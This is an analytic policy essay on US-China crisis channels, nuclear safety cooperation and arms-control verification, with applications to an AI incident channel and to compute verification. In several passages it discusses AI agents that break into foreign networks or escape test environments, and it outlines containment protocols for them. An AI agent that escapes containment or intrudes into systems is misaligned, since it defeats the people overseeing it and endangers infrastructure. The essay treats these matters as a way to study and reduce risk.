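One explanation is how China's government makes decisions. Orders travel down the hierarchy more easily than information travels up, and a junior official who spoke to Americans on his own initiative could face accusations of foreign influence. Nobody wants to talk until the top leaders have decided what to say, which can take days. This fits the 12-hour wait in 2001 fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the defence ministry refused Austin's call in 2023 on the grounds that Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

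That refusal looks more like a signal. Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese strategists write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, so a quick, calming conversation could waste an opportunity. In 2022 Beijing cancelled other military talks while leaving American calls unanswered, which an official merely waiting for instructions would not usually do.

Beijing may also believe that crisis lines encourage the behaviour that causes crises. On this view, American pilots will fly closer to the Chinese coast if they know that a telephone call can sort out a collision, and Beijing would seem to accept the flights as legitimate if it agreed to rules for such encounters. This argument explains a general coolness towards crisis lines better than it explains any particular refusal. It also doesn't explain why Beijing keeps negotiating new ones. Freeman and McFarland argue that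 the negotiations themselves help repair relations after a crisis.

None of the three explanations predicts the prompt answer in 2020. That call was different because Beijing thought an American attack might be imminent and wanted to know whether it was coming. An expert interviewed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) similarly says that China typically prefers private, direct contact when it is genuinely worried about escalation. It also helped that participants in unofficial (track 2) talks had told the Pentagon about the Chinese fears before Milley called.

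The explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If slow decisions are the main problem, a text line would help, especially one that lets a duty officer confirm receipt without replying. Christian Ruhl, a researcher on global risks, has proposed this feature for a US-China line. If Beijing refuses calls to show displeasure, better equipment won't make much difference, and Washington should expect silence right after it imposes sanctions or sells arms to Taiwan. Under the seat-belt argument, Beijing could say that a channel for apologies lets American laboratories keep testing dangerous agents carelessly. Washington could answer that only by showing that it had made the tests safer.

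Beijing would probably be frightened enough to answer a crisis call about an intruder in a nuclear command network. It might not be if the intruder had copied passwords from an electricity company, and it might prefer to use that incident as a grievance.

### A narrow channel in regular use

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, designed their proposed channel with this history in mind. It would carry only technical facts about incidents. It would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, and would exclude attacks that one state has clearly carried out against the other. Civilian agencies would run it, because Elmgren and Koh expect a political shock to disrupt military contacts first. Officials would also exchange routine messages when nothing was wrong, to keep the channel "operationally warm".

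The State Department could lead on the American side, since it already runs the risk reduction centre. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with the leading AI developers, would supply technical expertise. The Chinese foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and has close ties to the political leadership. Elmgren and Koh see those ties as an advantage, because technical officials could receive a message without first sending it up the political chain. Bypassing that step may be the hardest part of the design to achieve, given how Beijing handled the calls of 1999 and 2001.

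Three tiers would govern when and how officials use the channel. They draw on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describe information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government about a particular event. IAPS calls its own version of reporting "notification" because nobody would be legally required to report.

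The record supports the preference for routine use better than the preference for civilian agencies. Jiang refused a call from a president, and the ministry that kept the American ambassador waiting in 2001 was civilian. The one clear success in the table used the military line. The risk reduction centres are evidence for routine use, and Beijing seems more willing to send notices than to take calls. It gave Washington advance notice before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024, although no treaty required it to.

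Excluding state attacks from the channel would also be difficult, because in the first hours after an intrusion the victim wants to ask whether a state ordered it. The channel would have to accept questions about incidents that might turn out to be state attacks, and Washington and Beijing would have to move the discussion elsewhere once they knew a state was responsible.

A later IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, proposes a standing dialogue in which officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, notify each other of incidents and review them afterwards. The proposal is modeled on the US-China maritime forum of 1998. That forum's regular meetings are worth copying, but China suspended them in 2022, so the notification line should work even when the meetings stop.

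### What the 2026 channel still lacks

The two governments have not said who will staff their channel, which incidents they will report or what the recipient of an alert should do. Christopher LaRoche raised the last two problems in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. According to EconoTimes, he argued that one side could mistake a technical event for an attack unless both agree on when to give notice and how to respond. He cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of how rivals can communicate in a crisis.

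A crisis line needs staff with the authority to respond, as well as the endorsement of leaders. Somebody must be able to evaluate the AI model involved, decide whether the event is serious and get several agencies to act. Without such people, agreement between leaders produces what the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls "a channel rather than a process". The risk reduction centres could rely on duty officers because the treaties already specified what to report and in what form.

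A threshold for AI incidents is harder to write than one for missile launches. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. The definition sensibly excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable. But it might also exclude the June intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics service, which did no known harm to patients. An agent that entered a foreign power grid without disrupting it could also fall below the threshold, however much it alarmed the victim.

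One remedy would be two thresholds. The lower one would require only a short written notice, within a day or so, of any unauthorised entry into a system in the other country. The higher one, for events that could kill people or that involve military networks, would require an immediate message and an officer available to answer questions. The lower threshold would also generate some routine traffic, but it would embarrass American companies more often, at least at first, so they would probably lobby against it.

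A simple response can be enough. In 1967 Kosygin looked into Johnson's complaint but did not tell him the result. That would have been avoided by a rule requiring the recipient to confirm receipt at once and to say within a few hours what it has found and when it will write again. Such a rule would also give a cautious Chinese official something harmless to send while waiting for instructions.

Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, thinks that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres is pointless unless governments also regulate AI companies. The centres work because each government reports its own actions, but private companies build the most advanced AI models, and some of the break-ins of 2026 became known only because the companies reported them. "Pointless" is too strong, because Washington could still pass on what it learns and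 ask Beijing about what it sees.

The September texts don't oblige either side to use the channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the channel has no means of enforcement or verification and says it should be judged as a confidence-building measure. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees an advantage in such a modest arrangement. He told Lim and Kok that it doesn't require strategic trust, only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agreed that the two governments could easily set it up but questioned whether they would use it effectively.

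### What a government loses by cutting the line

In the earlier comparison, suspending an incident channel had an expected gain of 5.5 and an expected loss of 20 × u, where u is the chance that the rival answers. Only the 2020 call got a prompt answer among the five Chinese cases, so u is 0.2, the expected loss is 4, and suspension is slightly better. If the 12-hour reply of 2001 also counts as an answer, u is 0.4 and the expected loss is 8, which favours keeping the channel. Twelve hours might be soon enough for an agent that has broken into a power grid and done no damage, but far too late for one in a nuclear command network.

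Five cases can't settle the value of u, and the other numbers are invented. In this calculation, though, a government loses nothing by closing a line that its rival never answers (u = 0), so even a small gain from punishment would justify closing it.

It also leaves out everyday use. Suppose the two governments exchange one routine notice a week, and each is worth only 0.1 in the same units because it prevents a little confusion or keeps the staff in practice. Two years without these notices would lose 10.4, nearly twice the gain from suspension, even if Beijing never answered an emergency call. The figure of 0.1 is as invented as the others, but such notices do seem to be worth something, since the United States and Russia kept sending some of them through their centres during the war in Ukraine.

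Neither government has yet reported sending a message over the AI channel, so if it closed in December 2026, Washington would mainly lose the chance to build it. That could still be a serious loss if talks on a replacement took as long as those on the defence line.

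## Does technical exchange make a rival safer or stronger?

Governments use an incident channel after something has gone wrong, while technical exchange aims to prevent accidents by helping a rival's engineers keep their systems under control. Such help is more awkward to give, because a country with safer weapons or safer AI models may also be able to do more with them.

### A lock described in a speech

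Permissive action links are code locks on nuclear weapons. Senior commanders hold the code, so a soldier or thief who has only the weapon can't arm it. The first versions were simple electromechanical devices with codes of only a few digits. Engineers built later versions deep into the weapon, and some disable it after several wrong guesses.

The United States developed the locks because it was worried about its own weapons. In 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft with very few Americans guarding them. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went with them and became an early advocate of the locks. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces.

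A similar lock on a Soviet missile would protect Americans too, because a missile that a Soviet officer fired without orders would do as much damage as one Moscow meant to launch, and Washington would have only minutes to work out what had happened. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, gave a public speech in Michigan explaining what the locks were for and roughly how they worked, but not how to build one. The Kennedy administration hoped Moscow would adopt the idea.

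In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out that a country with a lead in a technology may share some of it because it benefits from its rival having it. They add that the early American code locks for nuclear weapons were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Soviet engineers later fitted code locks to their missiles, but it is unclear how much the Americans influenced them, since Moscow had its own reasons to keep weapons away from disobedient officers.

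A government that trusts its locks can also take more risks with its weapons, spreading them out and keeping them readier to fire. Congress, for example, was more willing to leave American bombs with allied units once the bombs had locks. Washington accepted that risk with the Soviet Union, which already had weapons ready to fire.

### Four attempts to make another country's arsenal safer

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied when this kind of help succeeds. He used archives and interviews to compare four cases in which the United States had reason to improve the safety or security of another country's nuclear weapons.

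| Country and period | Technology in question | Contact between experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple code locks | Little, and little needed | Washington passes on the idea |
| Russia, from the mid-1990s | Warhead safety and security | Close and sustained | Extensive cooperation |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks and warhead safety | Growing, until 1999 | No locks; some help with guarding nuclear material |
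| Pakistan, around 2000 | Modern locks | Weak | No locks; simpler equipment and training |

Ding's explanation is based on how complex the technology is. An engineer can understand a simple lock from a description, but a complex safety system also depends on tacit knowledge, the skill people gain by working together and can't fully write down. Experts from the two countries have to work side by side for a long time to pass it on, close to the weapons that both governments most want to hide. They need to trust each other to know where to stop, and that trust usually takes years to build. Without it, the help may fail even if both governments want it to succeed.

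American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists began visiting each other's laboratories in 1992, and they could talk as equals because both countries had tested hundreds of bombs. Pakistan had no such relationship with the United States, and its officers suspected that an American lock for their nuclear weapons might contain a hidden switch that would let Washington disable the weapons.

But two other explanations fit the same four cases. Leaders may refuse to help a rival because domestic opponents would attack them for it, or because the help might spread knowledge of how to build weapons. Russia in the 1990s was politically easier to help than China, since it was no longer an enemy and US officials feared losing track of Soviet bombs. Expert contact was strongest where the politics were also most favourable, so the comparison alone can't show which mattered more. The Chinese case is a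 better test, because the scientists got on well while many in Washington objected.

### What the laboratories wanted to share

In 1982 Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. He brought home a Chinese request for help with permissive action links. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that US Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes.

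The legal argument was weak. The treaty bans transferring nuclear weapons to anyone and helping countries without them to make them. Neither ban applied, because a lock is not a weapon and China had had the bomb since 1964. Ding's theory can't explain why Washington would refuse to share a simple lock, which McNaughton had described in public twenty years earlier. It better explains a refusal to share a modern one, which the Chinese probably wanted.

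Hecker went to Mianyang in October 1994 to visit the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues had concluded that Chinese warheads relied more on careful handling than on safe design. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, a design feature that keeps an accidental explosion at any one point in the conventional explosive from setting off a significant nuclear blast. They also seemed to lack explosives that resist fire and shock. The hosts said they were interested in working on weapons safety, lasers, computing and the control of nuclear materials.

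During the same week, the academy tested a warhead design that later helped China put several warheads on one missile. Hecker learned of this only decades later. Scientists can talk openly about safety while saying nothing about the work that will make their country stronger.

The State Department then limited the programme to non-proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised the contacts. Many of them feared espionage and worried about Chinese links to weapons programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. Hecker had hoped that work on permitted subjects would build enough trust to extend the exchange to weapons safety. Instead, Los Alamos lost its close ties with the Chinese weapons scientists.

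This counts against Ding's theory as a complete explanation. Chinese and American experts had begun to form the relationship he considers necessary, but politics and fear of spying kept them away from the most sensitive safety problems well before the 1999 scandal. His theory is better at explaining why the restrictions did so much damage. If the Americans could have explained warhead safety in a speech, limits on laboratory visits would have mattered much less.

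The exchange produced five workshops in its first two years. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine equipment for guarding and counting nuclear material into one system.

### The Cox Report

In 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held classified details of American warheads, including the W88, a submarine-launched warhead. In January 1999 a U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox, a Republican, completed a report on China's acquisition of American technology, and the report's accusations about nuclear secrets dominated the news. The government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and held him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors never charged him with passing it to China.

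A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage for the director of central intelligence that spring. It found that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up its weapons work. But the panel thought Chinese designers had more likely used it to guide their own designs than to copy American ones. It also urged Washington to assess the laboratory contacts separately because they might improve the safety and control of weapons.

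The formal exchange can't have been the source of the informant's material, because its workshops began only in 1996, but earlier visits could have been. One leak did come through scientific contact. Peter Lee, a physicist who worked on laser fusion at Los Alamos, admitted in 1997 that he had given Chinese scientists classified information during a visit to Beijing in 1985. He was trying to impress colleagues in his field, a risk in any friendly meeting between experts. The government had declassified much of that research by the time he confessed.

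After the Cox Report, American officials discouraged further contact, and China ended its contacts with the Energy Department's laboratories, so the break was partly China's own choice. The report's accusations had also hurt people in China, where many believed them and began to suspect that the famous founders of the country's bomb programme had stolen the work.

In the early 2000s the Chinese side offered to resume cooperation if Washington stated in writing that the earlier work had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, could get agreement on "legal" but not on "beneficial". Barack Obama had supported renewed exchanges as a candidate, but his administration did not write the letter either. A public accusation against a rival's scientists can evidently keep them away long after relations between the governments improve.

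### Rebuilding around the weapons laboratories

American laboratories found it easier to work with Chinese civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the two countries improved security at 11 facilities that held radioactive materials and removed thousands of radiation sources from 13 sites. In 2011 they agreed to build a nuclear security training centre outside Beijing, and it opened in 2016.

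Hecker, by then at Stanford University, also managed to meet people from the weapons academy again, at six workshops in Beijing between 2014 and 2019. According to Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, the organisers focused on threats and how to respond to them, and mostly avoided equipment design. They reasoned that China could by then build whatever security system it wanted, so they should discuss what it needed to stop.

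At a workshop in August 2016, young specialists from both countries imagined how terrorists might obtain radioactive material and spread it in a fictional city. In December 2017, participants used the same city to compare ways of detecting the material before an attack. Because the city was fictional, they could disagree openly about which defence would work without describing any real site. Later workshops dealt with North Korea's nuclear programme. Hecker had direct knowledge of it from his visits, and the Chinese participants could compare its progress with China's own early tests.

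The meetings also changed what some participants thought was dangerous. When Hecker began raising nuclear terrorism in 2004, his Chinese colleagues told him it was not a problem in China. It took several visits and workshops to persuade them to take it more seriously.

The pandemic stopped the Stanford programme in early 2020. The US government had already restricted civil nuclear exports to China in 2018, citing theft and military use, which ended the American company TerraPower's plan to build its first reactor there. Official engagement on nuclear security has since broken down, but experts still meet. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026), a Washington non-profit, reported holding a track 2 dialogue with two Chinese organisations at the training centre on 28 and 29 July 2026.

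Simon Thorpe, a fellow at NTI, writes that the participants agreed in July to keep humans involved at every stage when nuclear facilities use AI. They also discussed the danger of AI-driven cyberattacks damaging critical systems. Their agreement binds neither government, but it is more specific than the published Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit about where humans must remain involved.

### What each side lost

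China lost direct American help with guarding material in its weapons complex, and any chance that the laboratories would go on to work on warhead safety. It could still build more warheads, and its arsenal has grown to perhaps 600. Hecker says the weapons academy now has 23,000 staff, its own graduate school and research facilities that can compete with American ones in most respects.

Chinese weapons institutes also worked with Russian ones from the early 1990s until at least 2020. In 1994 Los Alamos scientists suspected that China might already have received Russian help with code locks. If so, the American refusal of 1982 had delayed China in getting the locks but had not prevented it. Russian scientists also worked with the academy on science relevant to weapons, and seem to have paid less attention to the security of nuclear material, which the Americans had put first.

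The United States lost most of its insight into the Chinese programme. The visits had been useful to American intelligence. Agnew took rock samples home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse, and three of the five Americans who toured the site in 1990 worked on intelligence. In a history of nuclear cooperation between the two countries, Yanliang Pan writes that information about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped Washington estimate the power of Chinese bombs more precisely.

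Hecker thinks the Chinese cared less about particular secrets than about how American laboratories worked, including how they trained people and tied computer models to experiments. China later rebuilt its own weapons academy along similar lines. Although Hecker doesn't present this as a concern, it should worry supporters of exchange, because experts who work together closely enough to teach complex safety methods will also teach some of how their laboratories work. But Chinese scientists probably learned more of this at American universities than in a laboratory exchange that lasted a few years and dealt mainly with guarding nuclear material.

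### Gains that are hard to count

Some results of the nuclear exchanges are easy to document, such as the removal of radiation sources before the Olympics. By July 1994, five Chinese specialists had also completed long stays at American laboratories, and they helped set up the system for tracking material at China's first two nuclear power plants. This supports Ding's view that complex practices spread through people.

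It is unclear whether these measures prevented a theft or an accident. Brandt and Hecker concede that the success of such programmes is difficult to measure. They cite good attendance and Chinese support for further meetings as signs of success, but people also attend meetings simply because they enjoy them.

Hecker believes that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but in the same account he says he isn't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because the Americans lost direct contact with it. Given that doubt, it is safer to conclude that the exchanges very likely improved security at civilian sites, where American experts could see the changes, and may have improved it at military ones.

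China's general safety record doesn't settle whether technical exchange makes a rival safer. Ding told Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, that China has achieved a "remarkable safety record" in civil aviation and nuclear power. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put the growth of nuclear power ahead of safety and that regulators could not keep up. Even if Ding is right, foreign help is only one possible cause. Newer reactors and strict domestic control are others.

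### Four ways that AI cooperation could backfire

Bucknall and his co-authors identify four risks of working with a rival on AI safety:

- The work might make AI systems everywhere more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, can make it both safer and more useful.
- The rival might gain more than its partner and narrow the gap between them.
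- The work might expose secrets about something other than AI. To estimate the danger that a model poses to a power grid, for example, researchers may need to know the grid's weak points.
- A hostile participant might use the access to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They consider these risks in four areas of research. They judge verification methods and shared protocols to be less challenging for rivals than shared infrastructure and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Sharing infrastructure is difficult because a computing cluster for safety research could also train a dangerous model. They don't advise governments to avoid the two riskier areas.

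The ranking is a judgment, since nobody has measured how much past projects leaked. Two of the authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Western and Chinese scientists, so they have an interest in finding subjects that rivals can discuss. The reasoning is still specific enough to check against an example.

#### A protocol for containing AI agents

Suppose American and Chinese officials write a common protocol for testing AI agents that can hack. It requires companies to isolate the test network, keep activity logs where the agent can't alter them, and name a person who can stop the test. It also specifies when a company must tell its government that an agent has escaped.

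These rules would not make any model more capable. They would give Chinese companies little advantage over American ones, because engineers in both countries already know most of the rules. Whether the talks exposed secrets would depend on how much detail they covered. A rule about protecting logs reveals nothing, but a list of the flaws that let an agent escape from an American laboratory might help someone break into that laboratory.

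The protocol also wouldn't give either side access to the other's models or machines. The bigger danger is political. Bucknall and colleagues warn that governments and companies often shape international standards to suit themselves. Beijing might propose a definition of an incident that covers the American accidents of 2026 but few Chinese ones, and Washington might do the reverse.

#### A joint test of hacking ability

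Suppose the two governments jointly test how well their models can hack. Measuring a skill doesn't improve it, but developers often train their models to do well on prominent tests, so a difficult new test could indirectly speed up progress.

The second and more serious risk is that sharing test methods and results could help a rival build more capable systems. Testers use elicitation, the search for instructions and tools that bring out a model's best performance. Telling models to "think step by step" once improved their results on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into some of their systems. An American who explained how to get the best hacking out of a model would also be telling Chinese participants how to get more out of their own models. Even the scores could help a government that wanted to build a better cyberweapon, because it could use them to track its progress.

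A realistic test also needs a realistic target. If the testers copied the network of an American water utility, the Chinese participants would learn where it was vulnerable. And testers might need privileged access to the models and the computers running them, which a spy could misuse.

Governments can avoid much of this by choosing different tests. They could measure how often models make false claims, or study how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. The risk of Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices will also depend largely on which tests they choose.

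### What a meeting adds to a published method

Protocols seem safe to share partly because they record what both sides already know. On Ding's account, sharing that kind of knowledge also requires the least contact. An American company could publish a containment checklist and Chinese engineers could use it without meeting anyone, much as Soviet officials could read McNaughton's speech. Meetings would probably add most to a rival's safety when engineers explain what a checklist leaves out, such as how they noticed that an agent was behaving oddly. Those conversations are also more likely to reveal sensitive information.

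AI safety may depend less on tacit knowledge than warhead safety does. Engineers can copy software exactly and run the same test on another model, which they can't do with a warhead. American and Chinese researchers already work together. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017 China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American research on AI safety, although most American papers have no foreign co-author. But academics who write papers together don't usually run the tests inside leading companies, so they may know little about how those tests fail.

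The Stanford workshops suggest a low-risk way to share some practical experience. Engineers from both countries could work through an AI's escape from a fictional laboratory, then compare when they would have stopped the test and whom they would have called. Each side would learn how the other thinks about containment without seeing its models. Companies could prepare by turning their own accidents into fictional cases with the network details changed.

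### When there is a secret to protect

Excluding a rival from an exchange prevents a loss if the rival lacks the knowledge, can't soon get it elsewhere and would gain more in capability than in safety. Methods for drawing out a model's hacking abilities meet this test, as do the details of how a company protects its model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. That is a reason to keep such subjects off the agenda even when relations are good, but it doesn't justify refusing to discuss other subjects.

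The value of withholding a method also depends on how long it would stay secret. If McGuire is right that China is eight months behind in AI, withholding a method that Chinese researchers would find on their own at the same stage preserves about eight months of advantage. That may be a lot for a method that finds flaws in power grids, but it is much less for one that keeps an agent inside its test network, since sharing that method could protect Americans during those eight months.

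Exclusion mainly leaves the rival less safe if the method is already public in outline, another country will supply it, or the rival will build the dangerous system anyway. China already had nuclear weapons when it asked the United States for permissive action links, and it kept building weapons after Washington refused.

Better containment might still encourage Chinese laboratories to test more dangerous agents, just as good locks on its weapons can encourage a government to keep them readier to fire. But OpenAI was testing agents that could break into other organisations' systems before it could reliably contain them. If Chinese companies do the same, withholding containment methods would do little to make them more cautious.

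## Can verification be developed without the state to be verified?

A containment method can make a rival's laboratories safer even if nobody checks whether they use it. A limit on AI development needs verification, because each government will keep to it only if it can tell whether the other does. Both must accept the result, and a state that had no part in designing the check may reject it. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for three decades about how to verify limits on nuclear tests.

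### Measuring a bomb through rock

In July 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield (explosive energy) of 150 kilotons, about ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Seismometers worldwide detect a blast that big, but measuring its exact yield is harder. Seismologists calculate a magnitude by averaging ground-wave measurements from many stations, then convert it into kilotons with a formula based on blasts of known yield.

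The right formula depends on the local rock. Hot rock deep under the American test site in Nevada weakens the waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries them well. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, give a formula for each site, in which m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons:

Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y

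Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A seismic magnitude of 4.75 means an explosion of about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk. A legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would have a magnitude of about 6.1, which the Nevada formula converts to roughly 470 kilotons.

American seismologists knew about this problem by the mid-1960s and corrected for it, but they had to estimate the correction because they had never recorded a Soviet blast whose yield they knew. The treaty would have solved this by requiring each side to hand over the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area. That exchange was due only on ratification, which the United States put off, and the two sides did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

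In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel chose a correction about half as large as the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) blame these accusations on the small correction. They write that with the best estimate, a few Soviet tests still seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but all fell within the scatter expected from legal tests. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group with a stake in the argument, but the formulas from Richards and Zavales also show how easily an American analyst could overestimate a Soviet test.

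### Geneva, 1958

Western and Soviet-bloc experts first tried to design a monitoring system together in 1958, sixteen years before the treaty. Starting that July, they met in Geneva for seven weeks to design a system for monitoring a ban on all nuclear tests. They took no measurements of their own, and their only data on underground nuclear blasts came from one American test of 1.7 kilotons.

The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying most blasts down to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170, which he thought could identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference recommended a system based on his plan but did not settle who could order an inspection when the instrument readings were inconclusive.

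The agreement on the network lasted about four months. In January 1959 American negotiators said new tests in Nevada had shown that the network would work only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. American scientists then presented a theory that a country could cheat by muffling a blast in a huge underground cavity. Soviet officials were outraged that a country supposedly seeking a ban was working out how to evade one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground.

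The American pessimism was partly mistaken. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s seismologists knew the number was close to zero. They had learned this largely without Soviet help. The U.S. government had paid for research and for a network of about 125 stations, most of them abroad, and by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the government had wanted in 1963.

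This is the best evidence that a state can develop verification without its rival. But Richards and Zavales estimate that the network planned in Geneva would have been about ten times better than Washington's 1963 standard.

### Seismometers in Kazakhstan, 1986

In 1979 American negotiators proposed putting an American seismic station in Obninsk, a city near Moscow. The Soviets accepted a few months later, but by then they had invaded Afghanistan. The United States, which was also freezing scientific exchanges, decided that its new technology controls did not allow it to supply the seismometer, and it withdrew the proposal.

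American scientists got their instruments into the Soviet Union seven years later through a private agreement. The NRDC signed it with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in Moscow on 28 May 1986, according to a Russian history of the project by Amramina and Pilipenko. It provided for three American stations within 125 miles of the Semipalatinsk test site and three matching stations near the Nevada site. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* records that researchers from three American universities set up the first station on 9 July.

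The stations had no nuclear tests to measure at first because Moscow had suspended testing, the Los Angeles Times reported that summer in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union*. They could still record background noise and how well the local rock carried seismic waves. In September 1987 the two teams set off three large chemical explosions to test the stations' sensitivity.

In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) described the agreement he had negotiated as a demonstration of seismic monitoring inside the country being checked. It showed that Moscow would allow American instruments and staff near its main test site, which American officials had long thought unlikely. It could not resolve the dispute over the size of earlier Soviet tests.

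The project was private only on the American side. Soviet leaders formally backed it and put Yevgeny Velikhov, the Academy's vice-president, in charge of their team. He said it was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed joint work, according to *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. One of the American scientists told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives besides science, but that he could still do valuable experiments. He was probably right about both, because Moscow wanted a complete test ban and Washington did not, so inviting the Americans helped Soviet publicity as well as seismology.

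### A blast at each site, 1988

The Reagan administration considered seismology too inaccurate and wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests at the test site. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, took a similar view of the remote methods then in use. The American alternative, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the yield. CORRTEX requires the host's permission, since the host has to say where the bomb is and let a foreign team drill beside it.

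In 1987 specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats, and they agreed to test verification methods on real nuclear explosions. This led to a formal agreement the next year, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The two countries exploded one bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September, and each measured both blasts with its own equipment.

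The results in Nevada embarrassed the Americans. CORRTEX put the yield of their blast at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismometers thousands of miles away put it at 140, the yield the Americans had planned. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, had already concluded that CORRTEX would not be much more accurate than well-calibrated seismology.

The experiment therefore did little to show that the American method was better. But it showed that weapons scientists could work at each other's test sites without giving away the design of the bomb, and it gave each side close measurements of an explosion in the other's rock. The treaty's new verification rules used both methods. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it took effect on 11 December.

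The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says the experiment's success led to ratification. Sceptics can answer that both had the same cause. The James Martin Center itself calls the experiment a product of the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. A Soviet leader who wanted better relations would both let American scientists in and accept intrusive treaty rules. Ratification also changed little in practice, because both governments had said they had been observing the limit since 1976.

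Van der Vink and Paine hold Washington more responsible, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations used doubts about verification to put off a complete test ban. A Pentagon official who had just left office wrote in 1988 that some colleagues saw it as an advantage that CORRTEX could not detect secret tests, because time spent on it would not go toward a ban. If the official was right, the experiment did more to remove an excuse for delay than to resolve a real doubt about verification.

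The two governments could write workable rules for measuring blasts at each other's sites partly because their experts had already taken such measurements there. An American team working alone could never have tested its cable beside a Soviet bomb. Politics probably explains why the treaty passed in 1990 and not in 1980, but it doesn't explain how the governments could write those rules.

### What there is to check in AI

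A foreign government can see a large data centre from a satellite and estimate its power supply, but it cannot tell from either what the chips inside are computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. The state doing the checking has to confirm that its rival has declared its computing accurately and kept it within the rules, and that the rival has not left out any large-scale computing. The paper considers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, since policing anything smaller would be far more intrusive.

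**Counting chips** would start with a register of who owns them. Inspectors could mark each chip with glitter in adhesive and photograph the random pattern, which is hard to copy. A chip could also help prove its location by replying to a coded message. The reply can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows the chip is within a certain distance of the sender.

Monitoring data centres means checking how busy the chips are and whether anyone has tampered with the equipment. Devices on the network cables could record traffic between groups of chips, and meters could measure the chips' power use. If the chips drew much more power than the declared work required, the operator would have to explain the difference.

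To have a training run checked, the developer declares the code, the data and some intermediate versions of the model. The inspectors, or a program acting for them, then repeat parts of the run and compare the results.

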